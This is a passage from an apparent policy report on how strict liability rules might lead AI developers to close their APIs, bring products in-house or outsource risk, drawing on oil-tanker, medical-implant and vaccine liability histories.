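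A better contract can also make the API more profitable than working in-house. If the developer can make the builder run the $3,000 test, expected damages on the API fall to $15,000 and the developer earns $45,000. Even if the builder takes the cost of the test off its fee, the developer earns $42,000, compared with $35,000 in-house. The API remains the better choice as long as its expected damages stay below $25,000, so the builder doesn't have to be as careful as the developer would be.

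If the builder won't test, moving in-house benefits society on these figures, because it prevents $15,000 of harm at a cost of $10,000. But the figures don't include the value of outside scrutiny. Nobody pays the developer for letting academics find faults in its AI model, so it has no reason to consider the loss of their work when deciding whether to close the API.

### Paying a bankrupt builder's share

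So far in the example, the developer pays for everything. Now suppose the law holds both companies strictly liable, again with 20% of the responsibility on the developer and 80% on the builder. The builder then has a 30% chance of losing its $10,000, which costs it $3,000 on average, so it will pay at most $97,000 for the API.

Under joint and several liability, the developer pays $90,000 of each loss, so its expected damages are $27,000. The API earns it $30,000 after damages, less than it would make from its own chatbot. Under proportionate liability, the developer pays only $20,000 of each loss, its expected damages fall to $6,000, and the API earns it $51,000. Patients bear the $21,000 difference in expected damages, so limiting the developer's liability to its own share would keep the API open partly at their expense.

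The result is different for a customer that can pay damages. A hospital-software company that expects to pay $80,000 of any loss would save $12,000 on average by running the $3,000 test, so it runs the test. The developer then earns $42,000 from this customer under either sharing rule, after the customer deducts its expected damages and the cost of the test from the fee. On these figures, joint and several liability leads the developer to drop the six-person firm and keep the hospital-software company. This produces selected-partner access even if the developer launches no product of its own.

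### What do developers' contracts do now?

Developers already use contracts to move some of the risk to builders. Anthropic's standard terms cap what Anthropic and a customer can owe each other at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The clinic patient never signed the contract, so the cap does not affect what the patient can collect from Anthropic. Except for indemnities, the cap could even limit what Anthropic recovers from a builder.

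Anthropic's customers have to cover claims against Anthropic that relate to the text and data they or their users submit, or to use that breaks Anthropic's rules. The patient's question about ibuprofen is user-submitted text, so Anthropic could argue that the builder must cover the claim. The builder could reply that the injury came from the answer.

The clause in OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 is broader. It requires customers to cover claims related to any application they build with the API, with no limit on the amount. That would probably include the patient's claim, but the six-person firm would still have only $10,000. A version dated January 2026 keeps a 12-month limit on what customers can recover from OpenAI, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms.

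Some buyers get better terms. OpenAI's agreement for US government customers, approved in April 2026, doesn't require the customer to indemnify OpenAI. It also lifts the 12-month limit for injuries and deaths caused by OpenAI's negligence. These changes may reflect legal limits on what federal agencies can promise more than the agencies' bargaining power.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) bar customers from using the API in clinical practice or to provide medical advice, so the clinic chatbot would break the contract. Google has in effect left one risky market while still supplying the others, as a supplier might in Galasso and Luo's model, although Google does not give liability as the reason in the terms. An academic could probably still use the API to study Gemini's errors about warfarin, because the study would not involve advising patients.

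OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) are less restrictive. The company says it does not intend its services for diagnosis or treatment, and it makes customers who use them in healthcare responsible for following the law. It also sells its own ChatGPT for Healthcare, and tells its users to verify the product's information and rely on their own professional judgement.

Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to cover paying API customers if someone sues over output that infringes intellectual property. There are exceptions, such as when the customer altered the output or combined it with another company's product. Both companies have kept their APIs open despite accepting this form of output liability towards many customers. Copyright claims may be easier for them to manage than injury claims, because a developer chooses its own training data and can filter its model's output.

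*Can we rely on information sharing?* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) examined the terms of five developers. All five supplied their services "as is" and excluded most kinds of damages. At that time, Anthropic's business customers had to cover essentially any claim related to their access, even if they had followed all its rules. Anthropic has since narrowed that clause. It may have done so to attract customers, which would mean competition limits how much risk a developer can push onto builders.

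Anthropic's main terms do not require customers to carry insurance, although that would be a fairly cheap protection against builders that can't pay claims. Perhaps the company does not yet expect many injury claims from API products. If that changes, it can end a contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, and it can suspend access if supplying a customer becomes materially more expensive. A developer with these rights has little need to close its API ahead of a strict liability law, because it can wait to see what the claims cost.

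### Could liability help a developer sell?

A developer's promise to pay for mistakes can make its product more attractive. De Chiara and colleagues study this with a model of a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, who uses an AI system to decide whether to take a risky step. The AI system is sometimes unreliable, and its advice is then no better than a coin toss. The professional can pay to check the advice, which catches some of the errors. The developer can spend money to make errors rarer, but the professional can't see how much it has spent. Both the professional and the developer can afford to compensate anyone who is hurt.

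If the professional is liable, they check the advice whenever checking is worthwhile. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, since it doesn't pay for the harm and can't charge more for an improvement the buyer can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the professional may become careless because the developer pays for the mistakes.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, the risky step is dangerous 30% of the time and causes harm of 20 when it goes wrong. An AI system that is reliable 80% of the time will wrongly recommend a dangerous step in 3% of cases (30% × 20% × ½), for an expected harm of 0.6. Raising reliability to 90% would halve that to 0.3. Given the example's costs, a liable developer would raise reliability to about 89%, but a developer that was not liable would leave it at 80%.

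Checking gives the developer less reason to invest. In the example, a check catches 80% of the unreliable advice. If the professional always checked, the same improvement from 80% to 90% would reduce expected harm by only 0.06, because the checks would already prevent most of the harm. De Chiara and colleagues find that when professionals get better at checking, the AI system can end up less accurate.

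Which rule works better depends on how reliable the technology already is. With the example's figures, making the professional liable is better when the AI system is reliable between about 14% and 65% of the time, because liability gets the professional to check. Above about 65%, making the developer liable is better. These percentages depend on the figures, but De Chiara and colleagues prove that the developer should be liable once the technology is reliable enough. If they are right, the case for developer liability gets stronger as AI improves.

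Developer liability could either reduce or increase access. More serious harm always reduces the use of AI when the professional is liable, but it can increase use when the developer is liable, because the developer invests more in accuracy and the product becomes worth more to buyers. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why Microsoft promised in 2023 to protect paying customers from copyright claims over its AI's output. Customers know that the promise gives Microsoft a reason to avoid infringement.

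But if the possible harm is large enough, no fee the professional would pay covers the developer's expected damages, so the developer stops selling. The developer may also charge more than the professional can afford if it expects careless use. In the clinic case, a developer might refuse to supply a builder it believed would never test its chatbot, even though it would supply a careful one.

One compromise would make the developer liable only if the professional had checked the advice. This rewards checking, but professionals may run pointless checks just to pass on the liability. The rule also fails once the AI system is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile. The professional then stops checking and accepts the liability, so the developer again has no reason to invest. Courts would also need proof of the check, which may be hard to get if the only evidence is the professional's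 word.

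## When does liability make firms outsource or let go instead?

A developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes has a reason to do the risky work itself. If the law instead lets a large company hand that work to a firm that can't pay, outsourcing becomes cheaper. In the clinic case, a developer that owed nothing for the chatbot's answers would have little reason to care that the builder has only $10,000. The patient would bear the rest of the loss, and neither company would count it as a cost.

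### Hiring a firm that cannot pay

In a numerical example from Brooks (2002), *Liability and Organizational Choice*, a large company can do a job itself or hire a supplier with total wealth of 500. The job is worth 100 if it goes well and nothing if there is an accident, which also causes damage of 1,000. Spending 2 on safety leaves a 2% chance of an accident, and spending 10 cuts the chance to 1%.

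If the large company does the job, it pays for all the damage, so it chooses the higher level of safety and earns 79 on average (99 − 10 − 10). The supplier can pay only about half the damage, so it spends less on safety. Together, the two companies then earn 86 on average (98 − 2 − 10). Outsourcing raises their combined earnings by 7 but doubles the chance of an accident.

The gain shrinks if victims can sometimes collect the unpaid half from the large company. That company can't see how careful the supplier is, and with these figures it can't profitably pay the supplier enough to make it take care. The table applies Brooks's equations to several probabilities that the large company has to pay what the supplier can't.

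| Chance that the large company pays the rest | Gain from outsourcing if damage is 1,000 | Gain from outsourcing if damage is 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 17 |
| 30% | 4 | 8 |
| 60% | 1 | −1 |
| 90% | −2 | −10 |

Doubling the damage makes outsourcing more attractive when the chance is below 50%, because the supplier's lack of assets protects the companies from a larger bill, and less attractive when the chance is above 50%. At 60%, doubling the damage is enough to bring the job in-house. Higher liability can therefore push the same company toward outsourcing or away from it.

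### Did hazardous industries outsource?

In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied hazards that make workers ill long after exposure. The delay makes it easier to avoid paying, since a small contractor may have closed by the time its workers fall ill. Ringleb and Wiggins statistically analyzed how many small firms entered the US economy between 1967 and 1980, and argue that changes in liability rules in the early 1970s gave companies a reason to spin off hazardous work. In a passage that Brooks quotes, they estimated that the wish to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations by roughly 20%.

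That is a large effect, but small firms can multiply for other reasons. Hamilton (2000) shows in theory that higher product liability can draw small, high-cost firms into a market with weak competition if average damage rises with the industry's output. Those firms need not be contractors that large companies hired to avoid liability.

A later study, *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability* (Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, 1992), looked at outsourcing more directly by examining vertical integration and the growth in small firms in industries where workers handled hazardous materials. Where exposure to these materials created a legal risk, companies were less likely to carry out successive stages of production themselves, and small firms did more of the work. Brooks also cites research on the petrochemical industry, where large companies hired contractors to train and supervise some workers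 even though the large companies were often better placed to do it.

Evidence on pollution is less clear. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares American states as they adopted strict liability for polluters at different times. Once it accounts for the possibility that a state's record of releases influenced its choice of law, it finds that strict liability made accidental releases rarer and less severe. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes because they were partly sheltered from liability, but their number did not necessarily grow. Risky work can apparently move to existing small firms, and an AI developer with an open API has many small firms among its customers.

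### Why did oil companies do the opposite?

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised the minimum federal limit on liability for a tanker spill from $250,000 to $10 million. Many coastal states set no limit. Tanker owners warned that responsible companies would leave American waters to small firms with poor ships and few assets, and President Bush expressed a similar concern when he signed the act.

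Brooks tested this prediction with US Army Corps of Engineers records of who operated each shipment of crude oil between American ports. The sample covered about 20 of the largest oil companies.

| Year | Crude oil the large companies shipped (million tons) | Their share of domestic shipments by water |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 55.5 | 27.9% |
| 1989 | 52.4 | 28.8% |
| 1990 | 109.5 | 62.2% |
| 1992 | 109.1 | 67.0% |
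| 1996 | 85.5 | 66.7% |

The large companies more than doubled their share in one year. In the UK, where liability did not change much, large oil companies shipped 12% more domestic crude in 1990 than in 1989, but the increase disappeared by 1991. Brooks also found that most independent tanker firms stayed in the American market and that their rates did not rise for long. This makes it unlikely that the oil companies took over the shipping only because they could no longer find anyone to hire.

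The speed of the change is a little puzzling. The large companies owned about 31% of the US tanker fleet in 1989 and 30% in 1990, so they can't have doubled their shipments by buying ships. Their share of the fleet rose to 42% by 1996, mostly because independent owners shrank their fleets faster. Brooks attributes the delay to the cost of adding and removing ships.

Some oil companies tried to distance themselves from the risk. Exxon moved its shipping business to a subsidiary called Sea-River, though it denied doing so to escape liability. Ashland and Marathon sold tanker operations, and Amoco left the tanker business. ARCO instead announced that it would carry all its own oil, citing the benefits of control. A Chevron representative told Brooks that managing its own transport was the best way to limit its risk from spills.

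Companies that kept using independent tankers inspected them more closely. *Transporting U.S. Oil Imports* (1992), from the Petroleum Industry Research Foundation, describes extensive inspection programmes and closer links with independent shipowners. The foundation receives support from oil companies, so it may have wanted to present the industry as responsible, but its account agrees with Brooks's figures. An AI developer could likewise keep a few builders and check their work. Those builders would still have access, but the six-person clinic firm might be excluded.

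The US had imposed strict liability for oil spills since the early 1970s. The 1990 reforms increased that liability and, in some states, extended it to more companies, rather than replacing negligence with strict liability. Brooks acknowledges that the study can't separate the effects of the increase from those of the extension.

Wood's 2018 doctoral dissertation at George Washington University, *An Investigation of Liability and the Oil Tanker Market*, comes closer to separating them. The federal act makes a tanker's owner and operator liable for a spill, but not the oil's owner. Some states make the oil's owner liable too. Wood compared the two groups of states using records of tanker visits to American ports. Tankers owned by major oil companies were more likely than other tankers to call at ports in states that made the oil's owner liable.

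This is the closest evidence here for the claim that liability pushes companies to bring work in-house. If an oil company has to pay for a spill whichever ship carries its oil, it has more reason to use a ship it controls. But states also differ in other ways, such as where the major companies have their refineries, so liability may not explain the whole pattern.

### Where does the liability stop?

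The studies of hazardous work and tankers are easier to reconcile if outsourcing removed liability for hazardous work but not for oil spills. American employers are generally liable for their employees' carelessness at work, but not for that of independent contractors. Arlen and MacLeod (2005), in *Beyond Master-Servant*, argue that this distinction encourages companies to hire contractors who can't pay damages. In Florida, a company whose oil spills from someone else's tanker can't avoid liability this way, because the state makes it pay any cleanup costs that the tanker's owner or operator leaves unpaid.

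Florida makes an exception if the tanker's owner or operator meets the state's financial security requirements. An oil company can therefore avoid this liability by hiring a carrier with enough money or insurance, but not by hiring a poor one. *Financial caps for oil pollution damage* (Faure and Wang, 2008) describes how the international convention on oil pollution instead concentrated strict liability on the tanker's owner. That gives the owner of the oil less reason to pay for a safer ship.

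The kind of harm probably mattered too. If a disease takes 20 years to appear, a contractor has time to close, but an oil spill is visible at once and people soon learn whose oil it was. Even where the law did not make an oil company pay, a spill could damage its reputation. Exxon spent $2 billion protecting its image after the *Exxon Valdez* accident, according to the insurer Lloyd's of London, which was fighting Exxon in court over who should bear the cost.

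Companies still looked for gaps in liability. In 1990 an entrepreneur offered to buy refiners' oil before its voyage and hold it until it reached them, for a fee of 10 cents a barrel, so that the refiners would not own the oil if it spilled. Courts can close some of these gaps. In a New York case that Brooks cites, a broker argued that it neither owned nor delivered the oil that spilled, but the court held it strictly liable, partly because it had been responsible for choosing how to deliver the oil.

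American law also makes exceptions for independent contractors. A company may be liable if the job is inherently dangerous, if it keeps control of the job, or if it hires an incompetent contractor. One federal appeals court briefly treated a contractor with too little money as incompetent, but it reversed that position in 1993. If the earlier position had lasted and other courts had adopted it, a developer might have had to check whether the clinic builder could pay for an injury. *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* (Van Loo, 2020) disputes the common belief that companies can escape liability simply by outsourcing. Its examples include technology platforms that connect consumers to app developers.

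### What would AI developers do?

A law that makes the developer pay no matter which builder runs the product resembles Florida's rule for oil owners. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would do this through joint and several liability. The developer would then have a reason to drop the clinic builder, inspect it or launch its own chatbot.

A law that makes only the deployer pay would have the opposite effect. The deployer is the company that offers the product to users. That is the builder if the developer sells API access, and the developer if it sells its own chatbot. In the clinic example, the developer would earn $57,000 a year from API access and $35,000 from its own chatbot, so it would keep the API open. But patients would bear an expected $27,000 a year in losses that the builder couldn't pay.

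Much of this depends on the chance that the developer would have to pay the builder's share, shown in the first column of Brooks's table. Under joint and several liability, that chance is close to 100% when the developer is also responsible for the harm. If each company owes only its own share, it is close to zero. Two strict liability laws could therefore have opposite effects on access, even if they defined harm the same way.

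The comparison with oil has limits. An independent tanker firm controls the voyage and the oil plays no part in steering, but a builder's chatbot may give bad advice because of a fault in the developer's model. The developer could then be liable for its own part in the harm, even if the law never made it pay for the builder's mistakes. Outsourcing would best protect the developer from liability for injuries that come from the builder's instructions, data or lack of testing.

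Developers could also copy Exxon and put a risky product in a subsidiary, which would keep the work in-house but legally separate it from the parent's money. This might not protect the parent for long. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Exxon Corporation was held criminally responsible for its shipping subsidiary's conduct on the theory that it controlled the subsidiary.

### Releasing the weights

A developer could also let go of a model by publishing its weights. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability could encourage this even when it is more dangerous, because the victims of a cyberattack would struggle to prove which open model the attacker had used. If the attacker had used an API, the developer's logs might show that its model was involved.

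Suppose, with invented figures, that misuse of a model through an API would cause an average of $100 million of damage a year, and victims could trace 80% of it to the developer. The developer would expect to pay $80 million. If it published the weights, damage might double to $200 million because people could remove the model's safeguards. But if victims could trace only 20% of that damage, the developer would expect to pay $40 million, half as much as before, despite the greater harm.

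Misuse is also hard to trace under negligence, but a court might then decide that publishing the weights was careless, so the developer has to weigh that risk against the benefit of being harder to trace. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability removes this deterrent, because a developer pays for the harm victims can trace to it, however careful it was.

This incentive is strongest when the misuse is hidden. Publishing the weights would not help a developer much in the clinic case, because the builder knows which model it used and would have to say so in a lawsuit. Publishing also makes it harder to charge for the model, since customers can run it without paying the developer. A company that earns most of its money from its API would probably need a much larger saving in damages than the one in the example.

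If developers did respond this way, outsiders could learn more about the model itself, contrary to what critics of strict liability fear. Ramakrishnan notes that researchers studying how a model works internally often need its weights, and that an API generally isn't enough. Releasing the weights would give them that access. But the developer could no longer see how people used the model, suspend dangerous users or correct a fault in every copy, and outsiders might know less about the harm it was causing.

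### Avoiding control

A developer can keep its API open and still become less involved in what its customers do. Arlen and MacLeod argue that making companies liable for employees but not contractors discourages them from controlling their workers, even when control would be a cheap way to prevent accidents.

In an older case, Standard Oil had given operating safety manuals to an independent contractor. The court treated the manuals as important evidence that the company controlled the contractor's training and so could be liable for the contractor's carelessness. A cautious lawyer might conclude that the company should stop handing out manuals.

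*Torts, Expertise, and Authority*, by Arlen and MacLeod, studies a similar problem in American health insurance. Insurers that review doctors' treatment decisions affect how much care the doctors take. But the law generally treats the doctors as independent contractors, so the insurers are not liable for the doctors' negligence. Arlen and MacLeod find that making the insurers liable would be efficient.

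For an AI developer, the equivalent of a safety manual might be a guide to testing medical chatbots, a review of the builder's instructions or an engineer who helps connect the leaflet database. If courts treat such help as a reason for liability, as the *Garcia* court did with Google's alleged work on Character.AI, developers may offer less. The six-person firm would keep its access but lose advice that could have made its chatbot safer.

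Staying away from customers also has legal risks. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer can be negligent if its employees fail to monitor how people use or fine-tune a model. A developer that stopped reading its logs to avoid looking responsible could give a victim evidence of carelessness. Making developers liable whether or not they were involved would remove their reason to avoid control, but it would again encourage them to drop customers they can't supervise.

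A company that controls a system can also lose the defence that it only passed on someone else's words. After the German ruling on Google's search summaries, a developer that sells its own chatbot would probably struggle to use that defence. Even a developer that supplies its model through an API may have a weaker defence than a website that hosts users' posts, because the developer's model composes the answer. In the clinic case, the builder wrote the instructions and the patient asked the question, but the model wrote the advice to take ibuprofen.

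## What did liability do to medical suppliers and drug makers?

In the early 1990s, several large American plastics makers stopped selling to manufacturers of medical implants because they feared lawsuits over products they had neither designed nor sold. The plastics makers, like AI developers that offer their models through an API, supplied a general-purpose input to many smaller companies that used it in risky products.

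### Five cents of Teflon

Vitek, a Houston company, was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints in the 1980s. Its implants contained Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the implant in 1983, and oral surgeons adopted it quickly. Several years later, surgeons noticed that the implants were fragmenting and patients were losing bone. In January 1990 the FDA told Vitek to warn surgeons against implanting any more, and in June Vitek filed for bankruptcy. The Los Angeles Times (1994) described thousands of patients with failed implants, some of whom had killed themselves. The implant's inventor had moved to Switzerland, out of reach of the lawsuits.

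The patients sued DuPont, which had money. It faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and spouses, although each implant contained only about five cents' worth of its material. Galasso and Luo put DuPont's total revenue from jaw implants at a few thousand dollars and its legal costs at more than $40 million over ten years. The House Judiciary Committee's *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (1998) gives lower figures for both, at less than $100 of Teflon and "several million dollars" in costs. By the higher estimate, DuPont spent about $61,000 per lawsuit.

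Galasso and Luo write that DuPont won every case that went to trial, but it lost at least one at first. An Oregon court awarded a patient, Judy Hoyt, $468,000 because DuPont had failed to warn consumers, according to The Gray Sheet's *DuPont*. In 1995 the state's appeals court held in the same litigation that a supplier is not strictly liable for failing to warn of dangers that arise when another company builds the supplier's non-defective component into a product, according to the summary in OregonLaws' *When seller or lessor of product liable*. The House committee found no final judgment against a supplier of implant materials.

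DuPont therefore suffered mainly from the cost of defending itself, although the law largely favored it. The patients also didn't rely on strict liability alone. In *Anguiano v. EI DuPont De Nemours and Co., Inc*, a 1992 case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, for example, 22 patients sued for both negligence and strict liability. An AI developer could face the same kind of pressure under negligence law, even if no legislature adopted strict liability.

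### Did the suppliers move in-house?

On 15 January 1993, DuPont wrote to its customers that it would stop supplying makers of permanent implants within about a year. It blamed the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of doing business with them, according to The Gray Sheet's *DuPont Discontinuing Sale of Raw Materials to Makers of Permanent Implants*. Makers of temporary implants, which stay in the body for less than 30 days, could still buy from it, but only under a contract that acknowledged this use and set terms for managing the risk.

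Benson (1994) reports in *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Regulation and Government Information* that Dow Corning stopped supplying silicone for permanent implants in March 1993, and that Dow Chemical withdrew most of its medical plastics. In a survey commissioned by the device makers' trade association, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to supply implant makers and gave fear of lawsuits as their main reason. Many of the others demanded strong indemnities and proof that the buyer had enough insurance and assets to honour them.

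The suppliers in these accounts withdrew from the implant market rather than start making implants themselves. DuPont had little reason to make them, since it had no experience with jaw joints and patients would then have had a stronger claim against it. Dow Corning already made both silicone and breast implants, so it was vertically integrated before the lawsuits began. It closed its implant business in 1992, according to Citeline's *Dow Corning Criminal Prosecution for Withholding Silicone Safety Data*, and filed for bankruptcy protection in 1995.

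DuPont later returned to the market. Its current policy allows its materials in permanent implants only under a written contract, and corporate-level managers must approve the plan for handling the risk. DuPont also makes devices and components for other companies under contract. This resembles giving selected partners access more than moving in-house, and it came long after the lawsuits.

### How bad was the shortage?

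Benson, who spoke for more than 700 device manufacturers, warned the Senate in May 1994 that patients could lose access to heart valves, artificial blood vessels and the shunts that drain fluid from children's brains. A month earlier, however, the Roanoke Times' *Implant Manufacturers to Quit Making Products* (1994) had summarised a New York Times report that no important product had left the market, though implant companies were struggling to find new suppliers. Some manufacturers had stockpiled about three years' worth of DuPont's materials.

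Smaller suppliers saw an opportunity. Medtech Insight reported that one of them, Corvita, offered a new plastic as an alternative to the materials that large firms were withdrawing. Benson said two companies had stepped forward to supply silicone, but he called that supply fragile because both were small. A manufacturer that changed materials might also have to wait years for the FDA to accept the new version.

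Five Democrats on the House committee denied in 1998 that there was any shortage, citing a trade register that listed several manufacturers of almost every implant supposedly at risk. But a register of existing products can't show which new implants companies gave up on, and Benson had called the loss of new implants the more insidious danger.

### Counting the missing inventions

Galasso and Luo searched patent records for those missing inventions. They sorted 46,645 American medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 into about 2,700 narrow technical fields and compared implant fields with other device fields before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures of those products might themselves have discouraged inventors.

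Before 1990, implant fields averaged 0.52 fewer patents a year than fields for other devices. After 1990, the other fields averaged 2.06 patents a year. If the gap had stayed the same, implant fields would have averaged 1.54. Their actual average was 0.56 lower, or 36% below the expected figure.

The fall could have had other causes, such as patients losing confidence in implants generally or implant makers fearing lawsuits against themselves. Galasso and Luo checked 32 hospital procedures and found no significant drop in demand for those that used implants. They also compared American implant makers with foreign ones, which faced the same product liability law when they sold in the US but could buy more easily from suppliers elsewhere. American companies' implant patents fell significantly more. The loss of suppliers is therefore a convincing explanation, though perhaps not the only one.

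Patenting fell at companies of every size, but it fell least, by about 18%, at the six largest patent holders. They could better afford the indemnities and insurance that the remaining suppliers wanted. Applications to the FDA to sell new high-risk implants also fell, by about half in the authors' preferred estimate.

The suppliers themselves lost little. Galasso and Luo found no clear fall in patents for the plastics used in implants, even at DuPont, which is consistent with their model's prediction.

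They estimate that the missing devices cost patients, hospitals and manufacturers at least $4.1 billion a year. The figure doesn't fully account for the injuries the devices might have caused, so it doesn't show that the lawsuits did more harm than good. Two earlier studies, one by Galasso and Luo, found that higher liability usually went with more research and patenting. This may be because companies work harder on safety when they have to pay for accidents.

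### The 1998 Act

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. In the law's findings, Congress acknowledged that courts had very rarely held suppliers liable but said that the cost of litigation was helping to drive suppliers away. The House committee described the bill as making a supplier liable for a faulty implant only if it also made or sold the implant, or if its material did not meet the agreed specifications.

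The bill's procedures were at least as important as these limits. A supplier could ask the court to dismiss it from a case early, before the patient's lawyers had obtained most of its documents. If the supplier's negligence turned out to have caused the injury, the court could bring the supplier back into the case after judgment against the manufacturer.

The five dissenting Democrats objected to the limits on discovery, warning that "neither the public nor regulators may be alerted to product dangers" if patients could not get a supplier's documents. A similar law for AI developers might keep more APIs open but make it harder to learn what a developer knew about its model's faults.

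Such a law would also discourage vertical integration. Galasso and Luo note that the 1998 Act protects only suppliers that take no part in designing, testing or producing the implant. Under the same rule for AI, a developer would be protected if it only supplied the clinic builder, but would lose that protection if it sold its own medicines chatbot. Developers would also have another reason to avoid working closely with builders.

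American implant patenting returned to roughly its earlier level relative to other devices within four or five years of the Act. It did not then rise above that level, which suggests that the inventions missing from the 1990s were lost, not just delayed. The Act may explain only part of the recovery, because manufacturers had also found new materials and offered suppliers better indemnities. Some suppliers were still withdrawing in June 2000, according to the University at Buffalo's *UB Scientist Warns that Bad Publicity, Litigation May Produce Shortage* (2000). By 2016, suppliers had relied on the Act in five cases and won them all.

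### Is an AI developer like DuPont?

The biggest difference between DuPont and an AI developer is how much revenue each would lose by withdrawing supply. Permanent implants used about $600,000 worth of three DuPont materials a year, out of a total market of $10.5 billion for those materials. Implants therefore accounted for about $57 of every $1 million in sales. An AI developer may earn a large share of its revenue from outside builders, so closing its API altogether would cost it far more.

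In the clinic example, the developer earned $60,000 a year from the builder before any liability. Defending one lawsuit at DuPont's average cost of $61,000 would take about a year's profit, even if the developer won. But with a 30% chance of an injury each year, and assuming every injured patient sued, the average cost would be about $18,000 a year, which the developer could absorb or add to its fee. DuPont, by contrast, could not have recovered its legal costs at any plausible price for the five cents' worth of Teflon in each implant.

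Some API customers are more like Vitek. A student or a two-person company might pay $50 a month and still build something that injures people. A developer could also treat all customers who build health products as one small market and drop them while keeping the rest, as Google does by banning clinical uses of its API.

A developer may also be more exposed to liability than DuPont was. Its model produces the harmful advice itself, so a court may be less willing to treat the developer as a distant supplier of a sound component. However, a builder that loses access to one model can often switch to another without years of testing in patients. But if several developers faced the same liability, they might all leave the same market, as the plastics makers did.

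DuPont stopped supplying its materials for permanent implants, but that policy gave it no reason to refuse a university laboratory that wanted to study how Teflon wears down. A developer that followed DuPont's example would ban the use of its model in medical products but could still let academics test the model on medical questions. On this evidence, liability may lead developers to turn away companies that build products while still giving researchers access.

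### When patients sue the device maker

Most device lawsuits target the company that made the device, whose position is closer to that of a developer with a first-party product. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) studies 45 leading device companies between 1995 and 2020 and the mass lawsuits that 16 of them faced. Those lawsuits involved more than 215,000 individual cases.

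While a company was fighting such a lawsuit, it was about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA to sell a new product in the same category. Competitors in the category also introduced fewer products, though the effect was about half as large. The slowdown did not spread to other categories. A typical lawsuit lasted about seven years, and applications recovered by around the second year after it ended.

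The companies kept inventing and filed more safety-related patents during litigation. The devices they introduced during and after it appeared safer, but this evidence is weaker than the rest because Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device. Some companies may have held back improved designs because a patient's lawyer could present a redesign as evidence that the original was defective. A developer facing lawsuits over its chatbot might delay a safer version for the same reason, though AI companies update their products far more often than device makers do.

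The study also found that lawsuits depend on what the public can see. Device makers must report injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, which usually publishes the reports. But between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let makers of devices in about 100 categories file some reports in a separate, unpublished system. The system had collected 5.8 million reports when the FDA closed it after a news investigation.

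Galasso and Luo found that public reports made a lawsuit more likely, but hidden reports made no difference once they controlled for public ones. Lawyers search the FDA's public database for possible cases, so an injury that isn't in it is less likely to lead to a lawsuit. People in the industry told the researchers that companies did not commonly use the hidden system to conceal serious incidents, and the researchers found no sign in the data that they did.

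Liability could also reduce outside scrutiny of AI if published faults lead to lawsuits. A developer would then have a reason to resist public incident reporting and limit what red-teamers may publish, even if it keeps its API open. Negligence creates this incentive too, but strict liability would strengthen it, because a patient could win by proving that the fault caused the injury. Requiring every developer to publish its incidents would limit this secrecy.

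### Why did vaccine makers leave?

Vaccine makers also sold their own products, and liability drove some of them out of the market. In the early 1980s, parents began to blame the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP) for brain damage in their children. Later research found little evidence that the vaccine caused permanent damage. According to the US Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), families filed nine lawsuits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

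Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, a family that believes a covered vaccine has injured a child must apply to a federal compensation programme before suing. The programme pays without proof of carelessness. If the injury appears on an official list and began within a set time after the vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. A tax on each dose, now 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents, funds the payments. Families can reject the result and sue, but the *Bruesewitz* ruling bars them from arguing that the vaccine's design was defective.

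By 1998, four companies had American licences for a newer version of the DTP vaccine, up from a low of one DTP maker. Two of the four stopped selling it within about three years, despite the Act. By a widely quoted count, 26 companies made vaccines for the US market in 1967, 17 in 1980 and five in 2004. The decline began before the DTP lawsuits and continued after Congress limited them, so low profits and mergers probably mattered as well.

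There is better evidence that the Act encouraged research. Galasso and Luo cite a 2004 study by the economist Amy Finkelstein, which linked three vaccine policies, including the 1986 scheme, to a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines. The other two policies expanded the use of existing vaccines, so the increase does not measure the effect of liability alone.

The programme works somewhat like strict liability for the injured family, but manufacturers can plan for it much more easily because they can add a fixed tax to their prices. They can't easily price in a liability that might be 200 times their sales. Compensation without proof of fault need not drive companies away if the cost is predictable.

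Like a vaccine maker, an AI developer selling a consumer chatbot could affect millions of people with one fault. But governments recommend childhood vaccines and buy many of the doses, and officials could list the injuries to compensate, whereas no such list exists for harmful chatbot answers. A developer may also earn much more from its chatbot than a manufacturer earned from an old vaccine, so it would have more reason to stay in the market.

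The 1986 Act also required doctors to report certain problems after vaccination, which led to a national reporting system with public data. Congress reduced what families could learn through lawsuits but created another source of information about harm.

### When safety rules kept samples from competitors

Some drug companies closed off access to their products for reasons that arose from safety regulation, not tort law. Their actions are therefore not evidence that liability leads companies to refuse access, but they do show how a company can use safety as a reason to keep outsiders away.

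A 2007 law let the FDA require safety programmes for dangerous drugs. Under the strictest programmes, only certified doctors may prescribe a drug and only certified pharmacies may dispense it. Thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, is restricted this way. The restrictions protect patients, but they also keep the drug out of the ordinary wholesale market.

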